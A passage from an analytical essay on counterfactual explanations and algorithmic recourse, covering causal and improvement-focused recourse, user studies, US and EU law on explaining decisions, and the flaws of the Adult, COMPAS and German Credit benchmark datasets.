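where $\delta_i$ is the size of the action and $f_i$ describes how feature $i$ depends on its causes. For the balance, this gives 25,000 + 0.3 × 85,000 − 0.3 × 75,000, or 28,000 dollars.

Changing one feature can also have side effects that work against a person. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual explanation recommends a higher altitude. The temperature drops by about one degree for every 100 metres, which may cancel the benefit. They prove that making the changes in a counterfactual explanation generally produces the record it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others.

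They also tried causal recourse on German credit data. A model classed a 32-year-old man as a risky customer for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. The ordinary method's advice was to wait six years. With causal recourse, the advice was to apply a year later for $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42 percent less effort. Across 50 people, the ordinary advice took on average 39 percent more effort than causal recourse for a logistic regression and 65 percent more for a decision tree.

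Karimi and colleagues prove that the action requiring the least effort never takes more effort than a feasible action taken from a counterfactual explanation, so the direction of this result was guaranteed. The amount of effort saved depends on causal equations that they fitted to the data and assumed to be true.

That assumption is the method's main weakness, as it is for counterfactual fairness. The method also requires that no hidden factor affects several features at once. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that observational data alone cannot identify even the graph. For the Adult data, a developer would have to specify how a degree changes a person's occupation and how a new occupation changes their hours.

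The developer must also decide whether an action replaces a feature's usual causes or adds to them. Someone who borrows money from family to raise their bank balance will presumably keep saving part of their salary, so the loan adds to the savings.

Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known, but argue that advice from ordinary counterfactuals makes causal assumptions too. It assumes that features don't affect each other, or that people can keep everything else in their lives unchanged without effort. This is a good reason not to treat ordinary counterfactuals as the cautious option, but it doesn't make a guessed causal model reliable.

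### Advice that aims at the outcome

Causal recourse predicts what an action does to the record, but it still aims at the model's prediction. It could recommend the cough drops, because they really do change the symptoms. König and colleagues therefore change the goal. For a person with record $x$ who takes action $a$, causal recourse and their own method, improvement-focused causal recourse, require respectively

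$$P(\hat{Y}'=1\mid x,\text{do}(a))\ge t\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(Y'=1\mid x,\text{do}(a))\ge t$$

where $\hat{Y}'$ is the prediction after the action, $Y'$ is the real outcome after it, and $t$ is the required probability of success. The second condition rules out cough drops and allows vaccination. On the Adult data, it would allow advice to marry only if marriage raised the income being predicted.

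König and colleagues argue that a lender should also want applicants to make changes that improve the real outcome. If the lender promises to accept people whose changes don't improve it, it commits itself to wrong decisions. If it makes no promise, people may make those changes and then find that the lender uses a newer model that rejects them. Changes that do improve the real outcome should also improve the predictions of any accurate model.

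The method requires even more causal knowledge than causal recourse, because the developer must know what causes the outcome as well as how the features affect each other. Using synthetic and partly synthetic data, König and colleagues show that it leads to both improvement and acceptance when this knowledge is correct. Even then, an existing model's prediction may not reflect an improvement, so they also design predictors for people who have already acted on the advice.

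Asking someone to improve is also wrong when the model has misjudged them. If a model rejects a woman for a loan because of her sex, though she would repay it, she has nothing to improve. She needs grounds to contest the decision, and König and colleagues treat contesting a decision as a separate purpose of explanations. They add that fooling a model may be justified when its task is morally questionable.

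### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can stop working because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, describe a company that invites software engineers to interviews if a model predicts they are qualified. The model has learned that good engineers often have a master's degree or a busy page on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A degree teaches skills, but GitHub activity is a result of skill and can be faked with free tools that post updates every day.

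Suppose the company invites applicants when at least half of the people with similar records are qualified. Of 100 applicants with busy GitHub pages and no degree, 70 are qualified, so the model accepts them all. The company advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, and 100 unqualified people use a tool to follow the advice. Now 70 of the 200 applicants with busy pages are qualified, or 35 percent, so the model rejects all 200 once the company retrains it. The 100 people who followed the advice gain nothing, and the 70 qualified people lose their interviews.

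König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if it still works after the company has retrained the model on people who followed it. They prove that advice can lose this validity when it changes features that are effects of the outcome, as here, or when such features influence which action the method recommends. In their experiments, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often became invalid after retraining, while improvement-focused recourse stayed valid across a wide range of simulated conditions.

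### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify several assumptions behind the belief that such explanations help people. The most basic is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Someone told to increase their income might look for a better job, which resets their length of employment, or wait for a raise, which lengthens it. If the lender's model uses both income and length of employment, a better-paid new job may not be enough to get the loan, while a small raise may be, even though both follow the same advice.

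One of the printed explanations for the Adult data gives an unmarried 22-year-old woman a professional degree and a 57-hour week, but studying for the degree would probably reduce her working hours for years. Another makes her self-employed without specifying what business to start. Wachter and colleagues suggested calculating changes in income and career together to keep the record realistic, but someone would have to choose the career.

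An explanation can also mislead by omission. Barocas and colleagues imagine a borrower who learns that she should earn more and owe less. Nobody tells her that length of employment counts too, so she changes jobs to earn more and the lender rejects her again.

The advice also assumes that the distance between records reflects effort. An extra year in a job might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two would give the same person different advice. Neither scale is based on that person's circumstances. On the Adult data, ten more hours of work a week adds the same distance for a student with free evenings as for a parent who can't find childcare. Even in the savings example by Karimi and colleagues, the $10,000 raise is the shorter distance only because salaries vary more than balances in their simulation, though many people would find it easier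 to save $5,000.

Advice takes time to follow, so it is useful only if the model doesn't change in the meantime. Lenders routinely retrain their models. A COMPAS model retrained on newer arrests could also rank the same defendants differently if the police moved their patrols. Wachter and colleagues have proposed that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise the lender must keep.

Advice may fail even if the model stays the same. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who follows advice to stay longer could stay too long. The explanations also treat decisions as yes or no, but the commercial COMPAS tool gives a score, and lenders set an interest rate as well as approving or refusing a loan. Learning how to qualify for a high-interest loan doesn't tell a borrower how to get a lower rate.

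Finally, the advice does not account for the rest of a person's life. Barocas and colleagues mention someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance but is advised, in the explanation of a loan decision, to spend more years with the same employer. Working the 92-hour week that von Kügelgen and colleagues' method found for a woman in the Adult data might reverse a prediction but would leave little time for anything else.

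On the COMPAS data, changing the charge from felony to misdemeanour can help reverse a prediction. A defendant who took this as advice might plead guilty to a lesser charge, and the conviction would then count as a prior in any later assessment. LEWIS avoided such problems by offering no recourse on COMPAS.

To give better advice, a lender would need to know more about an applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues point out that collecting this information invades the privacy of the people whose autonomy the explanation was meant to support. The lender also decides which change to recommend, and could choose the one that leads to the most profitable interest rate.

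### How people use counterfactual advice

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested what happens when advice ignores a person's circumstances. They asked participants recruited online to act as career counsellors for fictional students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. The participants chose up to four courses for the student to take before reapplying, and each course added one star.

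The students were short of money and risked eviction, so they needed to reapply quickly as well as successfully. Participants earned a bonus for plans that worked, and a larger one if those plans were faster. The model accepted or rejected students based only on their skills. In some tasks, a student could complete the recommended courses in two semesters, but in others the timetable made them take three, although a different successful plan took only two.

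The first experiment compared a single counterfactual with a ranked list of the three most important skills. The second compared the list with a bar chart that also showed how much each skill mattered, and the third compared it with two counterfactuals side by side. After excluding people who failed attention checks, Upadhyay and colleagues analysed data from 100, 100 and 102 participants, respectively. Each participant used both types of feedback in their experiment. The last two columns give the average time for successful plans only.

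| Experiment | Feedback | Successful plans | Semesters when the advice fits the timetable | Semesters when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 1 | one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 2 | ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 2 | bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 3 | ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |
| 3 | two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |

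In the first experiment, the counterfactual didn't significantly increase the share of successful plans. It saved a little time when it suited the timetable. When it didn't, most participants followed it anyway, and students waited almost half a semester longer on average. With the ranked list, participants more often weighed the skills against the student's need to hurry. Even so, 74 percent preferred the counterfactual, often because it gave exact numbers.

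Two counterfactuals led to successful plans more often than the list did, whatever the timetable. When only one of the two suited the timetable, the successful plans were also faster, averaging 2.13 semesters compared with 2.34 for the list. When neither did, the successful plans were more than half a semester slower than the list's. These averages leave out students whose plans failed, so whether the slower result is worse depends on how bad a delay is compared with another rejection.

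The experiments show that people can follow a specific recommendation too closely, but not how often this happens outside the experiments. Upadhyay and colleagues designed the awkward timetables so that following the advice would be slow. Someone facing eviction might also look harder for a faster route than participants who were planning for invented students.

Upadhyay and colleagues also cite a study by Yacoby and colleagues of how judges responded to counterfactual explanations in pre-trial risk assessment. The judges at first misinterpreted the explanations and eventually ignored them, relying on their own expertise.

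### How people judge an explanation that mentions race

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, studied how explanations affect people's judgements of fairness. They trained one logistic regression on the COMPAS data with race as an input, and a second on data processed to reduce racial bias. In September 2018, they asked 160 American online workers to rate the fairness of predictions from one of the models on a seven-point scale.

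Each worker saw one of four styles of explanation. Two described the whole model, by showing either the weight of each feature or the share of people in each category who had or had not reoffended. The other two concerned the individual defendant. One reported how many similar people had the predicted outcome. The other, a counterfactual explanation, listed changes that would reverse the prediction. For instance, a defendant named Nolan would have been predicted not to reoffend if he had been Caucasian.

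Every worker rated six defendants. For two of them, changing race alone reversed the prediction of the model trained on the unprocessed data. Dodge and colleagues found only 23 such cases in the test data, all close to the threshold.

Workers rated the predictions for these defendants as less fair than those for other defendants. The difference was significantly larger with counterfactual explanations than with feature weights (p = 0.02). Counterfactuals seem to have helped workers notice the individual cases in which race decided the prediction, which a list of weights doesn't show.

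The effect depended on the workers' existing views about using race to predict crime. About a third thought it was fair or were neutral, and they didn't rate the model trained on unprocessed data as less fair than the one trained on processed data. The other workers gave clearly lower fairness ratings when an explanation mentioned race. Dodge and colleagues found this pattern only after adding the workers' views to their analysis, so it needs confirmation in a study designed to test it.

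The workers, 79 percent of whom identified as Caucasian, were judging strangers. Their ratings don't show how a black defendant would feel reading such an explanation of their own case.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

The evidence is strongest for wasted effort. Upadhyay and colleagues observed people following advice that added an extra semester for fictional students, and König and colleagues showed mathematically and in simulations how advice can stop working. People with little time or money are probably harmed most, because a second attempt is hardest for them. If one group also needs to make larger changes than another, its members stand to waste more effort.

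There is little evidence about insult and blame beyond common sense. A woman who reads that she should have been a man, or a defendant who reads that he should have been white, may well feel insulted. Dodge and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they measured outsiders' judgments of fairness, not the feelings of the person concerned.

There is even less evidence of pressure on private choices. None of these studies observed anyone marrying, or considering it, because of a model. Generators do recommend marriage, as the published explanations for the Adult data show, and people tend to follow specific advice, but choosing courses for an invented student is very different from choosing a spouse.

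Barocas and colleagues are particularly worried that explanations can present discrimination as a personal shortcoming. A search for the easiest change may leave out race even when race largely determined the decision, and the person may conclude that the result was under their control. The invented defendant with 10 priors shows that a search can leave out race in this way. On the range scale, the explanation is "if you had had 7 priors", although the model doesn't flag a white defendant with 10. However, none of these studies tested whether people who receive such explanations blame themselves or are less likely to complain.

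None of this evidence comes from a deployed system. Barocas and colleagues base their argument on hypothetical borrowers, König and colleagues use constructed examples and simulations, and the experiments with people used invented students or defendants the participants had never met. They document no case of a rejected applicant being harmed by following counterfactual advice from a real institution.

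### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses an application to state its specific reasons, in practice no more than four, but not to give the applicant advice. Barocas and colleagues explain that these must be the actual reasons and must include every principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

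The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests finding the reasons for a denial by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 50 points. An applicant gets 15 for income and 30 for years in the job, while people who just passed average 28 and 22. Income is the principal reason, because the applicant scores 13 points below that average on income and 8 points above it on years in the job. Yet the applicant needs only 5 more points, so a counterfactual explanation might recommend staying in the same job for another two years. That could be useful advice, but on its own it would omit the reason the law requires the lender to give.

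The same Act also forbids lenders from basing decisions on race, sex or marital status. Under the rule, a lender whose principal reason was race would have to disclose it and so admit to breaking the law, but a nearest counterfactual that mentions only income would hide that reason.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), an Austrian credit case. It held that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. The Court accepted counterfactual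 information as one possible way to explain a decision, but did not require it in every case.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with the help of certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring and some for assessing the risk of reoffending. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Commission later proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

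These American and European provisions concern a decision already made. They don't require the institution to tell people how to get a different decision next time, to check that its advice would improve their lives, or to accept them if they follow it.

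## What results on COMPAS and Adult can show about real decisions

American and European law on explanations applies to decisions that institutions make about people. Most experiments on counterfactual explanations use two public datasets, COMPAS and Adult. Adult contains no decisions, and the COMPAS data don't clearly show whom the courts released before trial. Some results still apply to banks and courts, but others hold only for the datasets.

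### How the two datasets became standard

Adult is one of the free datasets hosted by the UCI Machine Learning Repository. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces its use in fairness research to a 2009 paper by Calders and colleagues, who chose it partly because it records protected attributes such as sex and race. A 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues made it popular, and two major software packages for fairness research later included it as a standard example. By 2021, Ding and colleagues found more than 300 fairness papers that used it.

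COMPAS became standard much faster, because ProPublica's 2016 investigation started a dispute over how to measure fairness, and ProPublica published its data. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants, because among people with no new arrest, black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe replied with a different measure. Among people with a medium or high score, similar shares of black and white defendants had a new arrest (63 and 59 percent). Theorists then proved that a tool generally can't satisfy both standards when the groups have different arrest rates. Researchers could test each new definition of fairness on the published records.

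Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found 226 datasets in 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to June 2021. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit, a set of loans from the 1970s, in 35. More than 100 datasets appeared only once. Fabris and colleagues suggest that early, influential papers made Adult, COMPAS and German Credit well known, which gave researchers an incentive to test new methods on them.

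Researchers studying explanations adopted the same data. CARLA, a software library by Pawelczyk and colleagues, runs 11 generators on Adult, COMPAS and the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Before such libraries existed, researchers often compared their work with whichever generator had usable code.

Researchers still use both datasets. In 2026, Cavus and Yardimci used Adult to compare recourse between groups, and Pan and colleagues tested language models on both datasets. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses Adult's income prediction task to study programs that language models write.

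### Adult records income, not decisions

The Adult data come from answers to a government survey in March 1994, so they contain no applications or refusals. Karimi and colleagues nevertheless presented Adult as an example of loan approval when they tested their generator MACE, and Cavus and Yardimci list it among five benchmarks for lending and credit scoring.

Unlike Adult, a lender's records would cover people who had asked for a loan, and would include their debts and payment history. The outcome to predict would be whether they repaid, not how much they earned. Someone who earns 30,000 dollars may repay every instalment while someone who earns 60,000 defaults, so an accurate model of income can still be a poor model of credit risk. Fabris and colleagues call Adult's income prediction task contrived and doubt that it has much social use.

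Trained interviewers conducted the survey, and the original sample represented the population of the United States. But people tend to under-report their income in such surveys, and about 7 percent of the records have missing values. To protect people's identities, the Census Bureau also recorded every capital gain above $99,999 as $99,999. A counterfactual explanation that gives someone a capital gain of $99,999 could therefore stand for any larger amount.

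### The $50,000 threshold

Adult's label divides people at an income of $50,000, but the median income in 1994 was $26,000. Ding and colleagues calculate that the threshold was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for black people and the 89th for women, so only about one woman in nine is in the favourable class.

A model can be right about most women in the Adult dataset by predicting a low income for them. A standard logistic regression was right for 85 percent of people overall, but for 91.4 percent of black people and 92.7 percent of women. This makes the dataset unusual, because in other settings models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

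To test how much the income threshold mattered, Ding and colleagues needed exact incomes, which Adult's label omits. They searched more than 400 variables in the Current Population Survey for matches to Adult's columns and built a slightly larger version of the dataset, with 49,531 people and their incomes in dollars. They then retrained the model at a series of thresholds from about $6,000 to $70,000.

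The model's accuracy and its departures from demographic parity and equal opportunity changed substantially with the income threshold, as did the results of three common methods for making a model fairer. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A researcher who tests such a method only on Adult, which uses the $50,000 threshold, would therefore underestimate how much accuracy would be lost in a decision that favours about half the population.

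Ding and colleagues did not generate counterfactual explanations, but the threshold should affect them too. A lower threshold would put many more women on the favourable side, so a generator that returns real records would have more women to choose from. Rejected women would probably need smaller changes. The gap between their recourse burden and men's could grow or shrink, because the threshold would move for men as well.

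### The proposed replacement

Ding and colleagues also built new datasets from the American Community Survey, a much larger census survey, and released them with a software package called folktables. It offers five prediction tasks. One is whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the others concern employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time. Each task has 255 versions, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each of five years. The national income data for 2018 cover 1,664,500 people.

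Ding and colleagues used the new data to check whether results from one place hold in another. A method that reduced the departure from demographic parity by 10 percentage points in some states had almost no effect in others. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in the rest, its accuracy and fairness could rise or fall. But fairness measures barely changed between 2014 and 2018.

The table compares the reconstructed 1994 data with the new income data. The middle columns show the share of actual high earners whom the model classified as high earners.

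| Data | Accuracy | White high earners | Black high earners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 86.4% | 58.0% | 46.5% | 11.5 points |
| 2018 | 80.8% | 66.5% | 51.7% | 14.8 points |

The gap remained in the larger and newer dataset. It is harder to say that it grew over time, because $50,000 was worth less in 2018. About 37 percent of people in the national data were above that threshold, compared with 24 percent in Adult, and Ding and colleagues found that moving the threshold changes such gaps.

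The new datasets use more recent data and let researchers vary the income threshold, but they don't contain decisions either. Ding and colleagues present them as a way to compare methods, not to study discrimination in employment or lending. They also found that a fairness gap can change when the same model moves from one American state to another, so there is little reason to expect a gap measured on Adult to stay the same at a bank, where the task, the people and the decade are all different.

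### Whose income the label records

*Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018), which presents a system for detecting misleading comparisons in databases, claims that Adult records household income for married people. In the raw data, 30 percent of men and 11 percent of women had a high income. After the system adjusted for other differences between the groups, the shares were 25 and 23 percent. Marital status accounted for most of the raw difference, because the data contain more married men than married women and married people more often have high incomes.

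The paper suggests that tax rules may be responsible. It says the income figure is adjusted gross income, which is the income reported on a tax return after certain deductions, and that married couples who file together report one figure for both. It concludes that nobody should use Adult to investigate discrimination by sex.

Suppose two single people each earn $30,000, which puts both in the lower income class. If they marry and file taxes jointly, their combined income of $60,000 is above the threshold. A model trained on such labels would learn that marriage predicts a high income even if marriage had no effect on anyone's pay. It could then produce the explanation "if you had been married" because of how couples file taxes, not because employers prefer married people.

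The same problem could affect the random forest that Goethals and colleagues trained without the sex feature. Its explanations for women involved changing their status to "married" or "husband", perhaps partly because the label counts some couples' incomes together.

The evidence that Adult's label reflects household income is incomplete. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* (1996) page, which describes Adult, lists "AGI>100" among the conditions for including a person, where AGI presumably means adjusted gross income. OpenML, a website that hosts datasets, has documentation for a related census dataset whose label is based on total personal income. The documentation contrasts this with adjusted gross income and warns that the label may behave differently from Adult's. However, Ding and colleagues, who matched Adult to the original survey row by row, describe Adult's label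 as a person's own income. Even *Bias in OLAP Queries* says only that the figure "could be household income". A researcher could settle the question by comparing married people's labels with their personal incomes in the survey. Until then, Adult is a poor basis for claims about why a model favours married people.

### What the COMPAS label measures

The COMPAS label has a different weakness. It records new arrests, so it misses offences that the police never detect and counts mistaken arrests as offences. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, point out that this error differs by race, because the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Restricting the label to violent crime doesn't solve the problem, since the chance that a violent offence leads to an arrest also varies with race.

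Prior offences have the same weakness. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. In her experience, she could infer little from a black man's three past arrests, because the police there arrested black men "all the time for trivial things", but the same record was a bad sign for a white man. A counterfactual explanation such as "if you had had 7 priors instead of 10" treats each prior as if it reflected the same amount of conduct for everyone.

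The race entry is also unclear, because the data list Hispanic as a race, while official American statistics treat it as an ethnicity that a person of any race can have. One of DiCE's explanations for the black woman with 10 priors changes her race to Hispanic. She could have been both, but the file records only one race for each person.

The label also fits bail decisions poorly. American courts can justify pretrial detention mainly by the risk that the defendant will flee or commit a violent crime, but the usual label combines violent and non-violent offences and leaves out missed court dates. Its two-year follow-up can also continue long after the defendant's case has ended.

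The data also can't show how a detained defendant would have behaved after release, because a person in jail can't be arrested for a crime in the community. Fabris and colleagues add that the COMPAS data don't clearly indicate whether the court detained or released a defendant before trial. The statement "You would have got bail if you had been Caucasian" therefore describes a model's prediction of new arrests, and the researchers added the part about bail.

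Most places let judges overrule a risk assessment tool, though Kentucky releases some low-risk defendants automatically. Some studies suggest that judges overrule the tool more often for black defendants. Officials also decide what counts as high risk. Bao and colleagues cite a comparison of several tools in which the predicted chance of a new arrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10 to 42 percent. So a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. Bao and colleagues object to papers that treat good results on COMPAS as progress in criminal justice.

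### The 998 extra reoffenders

Many researchers have also trained their models on a file with a sampling error, which the economist Matias Barenstein describes in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica collected arrests until the end of March 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they had received their score by 1 April 2014. It dropped people with later scores if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one, so the file wrongly includes 998 reoffenders.

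| | People | New arrest within two years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica's file | 7,214 | 3,251 | 45.1% |
| Corrected file | 6,216 | 2,253 | 36.2% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. It compared black and white defendants who had no new arrest, and the error added no one to that group. The share of reoffenders with a low score also hardly changed, because the 998 extra people had scores much like those of the other reoffenders. But among people with a medium or high score, the share who had a new arrest falls from 61 to 52 percent, so these scores were less reliable than they had seemed.

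The error has a similarly mixed effect on counterfactual explanations. Suppose a researcher trains a logistic regression on ProPublica's file, and the extra reoffenders resemble the others in every feature. The file contains 3,251 reoffenders when it should contain 2,253, so the error multiplies everyone's predicted odds of a new arrest by 3,251/2,253, or 1.44. A defendant with a 45 percent chance has odds of 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The error raises the odds to 1.18, or a 54 percent chance, and the model flags the defendant.

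Because of the error, the model flags everyone whose chance should be between about 41 and 50 percent and gives them an explanation of how to avoid a flag they would not otherwise get. People with a higher chance get an explanation that asks for too large a change. Both effects distort the measured size of the recourse burden. But the weight of each feature stays the same, so the test for direct use of race remains valid. If being black raises the predicted risk in this model, it also does so in a model trained on the corrected file.

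### Models with race and a tool without it

Researchers often include race as an input when they train models on the COMPAS data, but the commercial tool does not use it. Northpointe has also pointed out that the published data lack several of the tool's risk factors. The tool's questionnaire has more than 130 questions, including one about how much crime there is in the defendant's neighbourhood. Because the tool has no race input to change, an auditor would have to look for proxies, and answers about the neighbourhood would be an obvious place to start.

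COMPAS takes sex into account, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered this in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Police had found Eric Loomis driving a car that someone had used in a shooting, and he pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer. The judge, who had seen his COMPAS scores, sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using a secret formula violated his right to due process, and he objected separately to its use of sex as a factor.

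Both sides accepted that men reoffend more often than women. They disagreed about whether the tool treated being male as a risk factor or only compared each defendant with others of the same sex. The court held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate and did not violate due process. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. Judges could still consider the scores if they received written warnings about the tool's limitations. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

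A feature flip could have helped with the factual dispute. Northpointe could have rescored Loomis's answers with only his sex changed and reported the new score without revealing the formula. But a lower score for a woman with the same answers would not have won him the case, because the court accepted the use of sex to improve accuracy.

### Why researchers keep using them

Researchers who know about these flaws still have reasons to use the datasets. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms by Bao and colleagues but reports results on COMPAS because it improves on a method that earlier researchers had demonstrated with those data. It presents the results only as a technical comparison. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes Adult, COMPAS and a corrected version of German Credit because researchers in the field expect them, and adds three tasks from the newer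 census data.

Comparability is a good reason to use COMPAS and Adult only if everyone uses the same data, and versions with the same name can differ greatly. The COMPAS data in CARLA have 10,000 records, with 65 percent in the favourable class, compared with 55 percent in ProPublica's two-year file. Pawelczyk and colleagues use 45,222 people from Adult, while *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* uses 26,904 after removing the sampling weight and then deleting duplicates. Without the weight, two people with the same age, job and family situation look like one person entered twice, so the deletion probably removed many real people. A shared library such as CARLA reduces this problem by giving everyone the same dataset, prepared in the same way.

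Another defence is that the datasets contain known disparities, so researchers can check whether a new method finds them. *FairTest* (2015), for example, reports that its method confirmed the known difference between men's and women's incomes in Adult. This is a useful first check, but nobody knows how much of that difference comes from discrimination. To test whether a method measures discrimination correctly, a researcher needs to know the right answer, as in a simulation where the researcher decides how much the model penalises one group. Fabris and colleagues report that Bao and colleagues suggest well-designed simulations as an alternative to COMPAS.

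The lack of open alternatives is a stronger defence of using COMPAS and Adult. Institutions rarely publish their decisions together with people's race and sex, and many of the datasets that Fabris and colleagues found only once are not public. German Credit, the third most popular dataset, comes from a real bank but has worse errors than Adult. Its documentation reversed the codes for foreign workers, so an explanation that appears to read "if you had not been a foreign worker" means the opposite.

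It is also impossible to recover people's sex from German Credit, because the code for single men includes women who are married, separated or divorced. Cavus and Yardimci compare "single men" with everyone else in this dataset, so the group they treat as male probably includes some women.

### Which results carry over

Most of these flaws don't invalidate results about what a generator can do. One printed explanation is enough to show that DiCE can suggest a change of race, and the random forest without sex as an input shows that an explanation can still change a woman's relationship value to "husband". Wrong labels don't affect such results, because the explanation describes the model as trained, including any mistakes it learned.

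Comparisons between generators can apply to real decisions if they hold on several datasets. The table shows part of the CARLA comparison for neural networks, with numbers given as averages per explanation. An unnecessary change is one that the researchers could undo without losing the favourable prediction, and a violation is a change to a feature that should have stayed fixed. Growing Spheres searches at random in a widening area around the person's record. REVISE uses a generative model to keep its suggestions realistic.

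| Generator | Unnecessary changes, Adult | Unnecessary changes, Give Me Some Credit | Violations, Adult | Violations, Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.77 | 6.64 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 4.45 | 6.56 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| REVISE | 8.65 | 9.50 | 1.33 | 0.97 |

On both datasets, DiCE made the fewest unnecessary changes and REVISE the most. The methods also rank in the same order for violations on both. It is therefore reasonable to expect REVISE to change more than it needs to on a bank's data as well. The numbers differ too much between the two datasets to be applied to other data. For instance, Growing Spheres made nearly twice as many unnecessary changes on one dataset as on the other.

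How often explanations change race, sex or age depends heavily on the features available. A lender's model would also use data on debts and missed payments, which would give a generator more ways to reverse a decision than it has on Adult or COMPAS. The share of explanations that change age, for example, may be quite different at a bank than on Adult.

How biased a model trained on Adult or COMPAS is gives almost no indication of how biased a particular bank's or court's decisions are. The bias found on Adult reflects American incomes in 1994, a high income threshold and perhaps the tax returns of married couples. The bias found on COMPAS reflects arrests in one Florida county and the researcher's choice of features.

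ProPublica's comparison of error rates is different because it uses the commercial tool's own scores. It is evidence about a real system in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, with arrests as the measure of reoffending, but it doesn't show what judges did with the scores. Bahl, Topaz and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* that using the tool in Broward County reduced confinement across demographic groups but widened the differences between racial groups.
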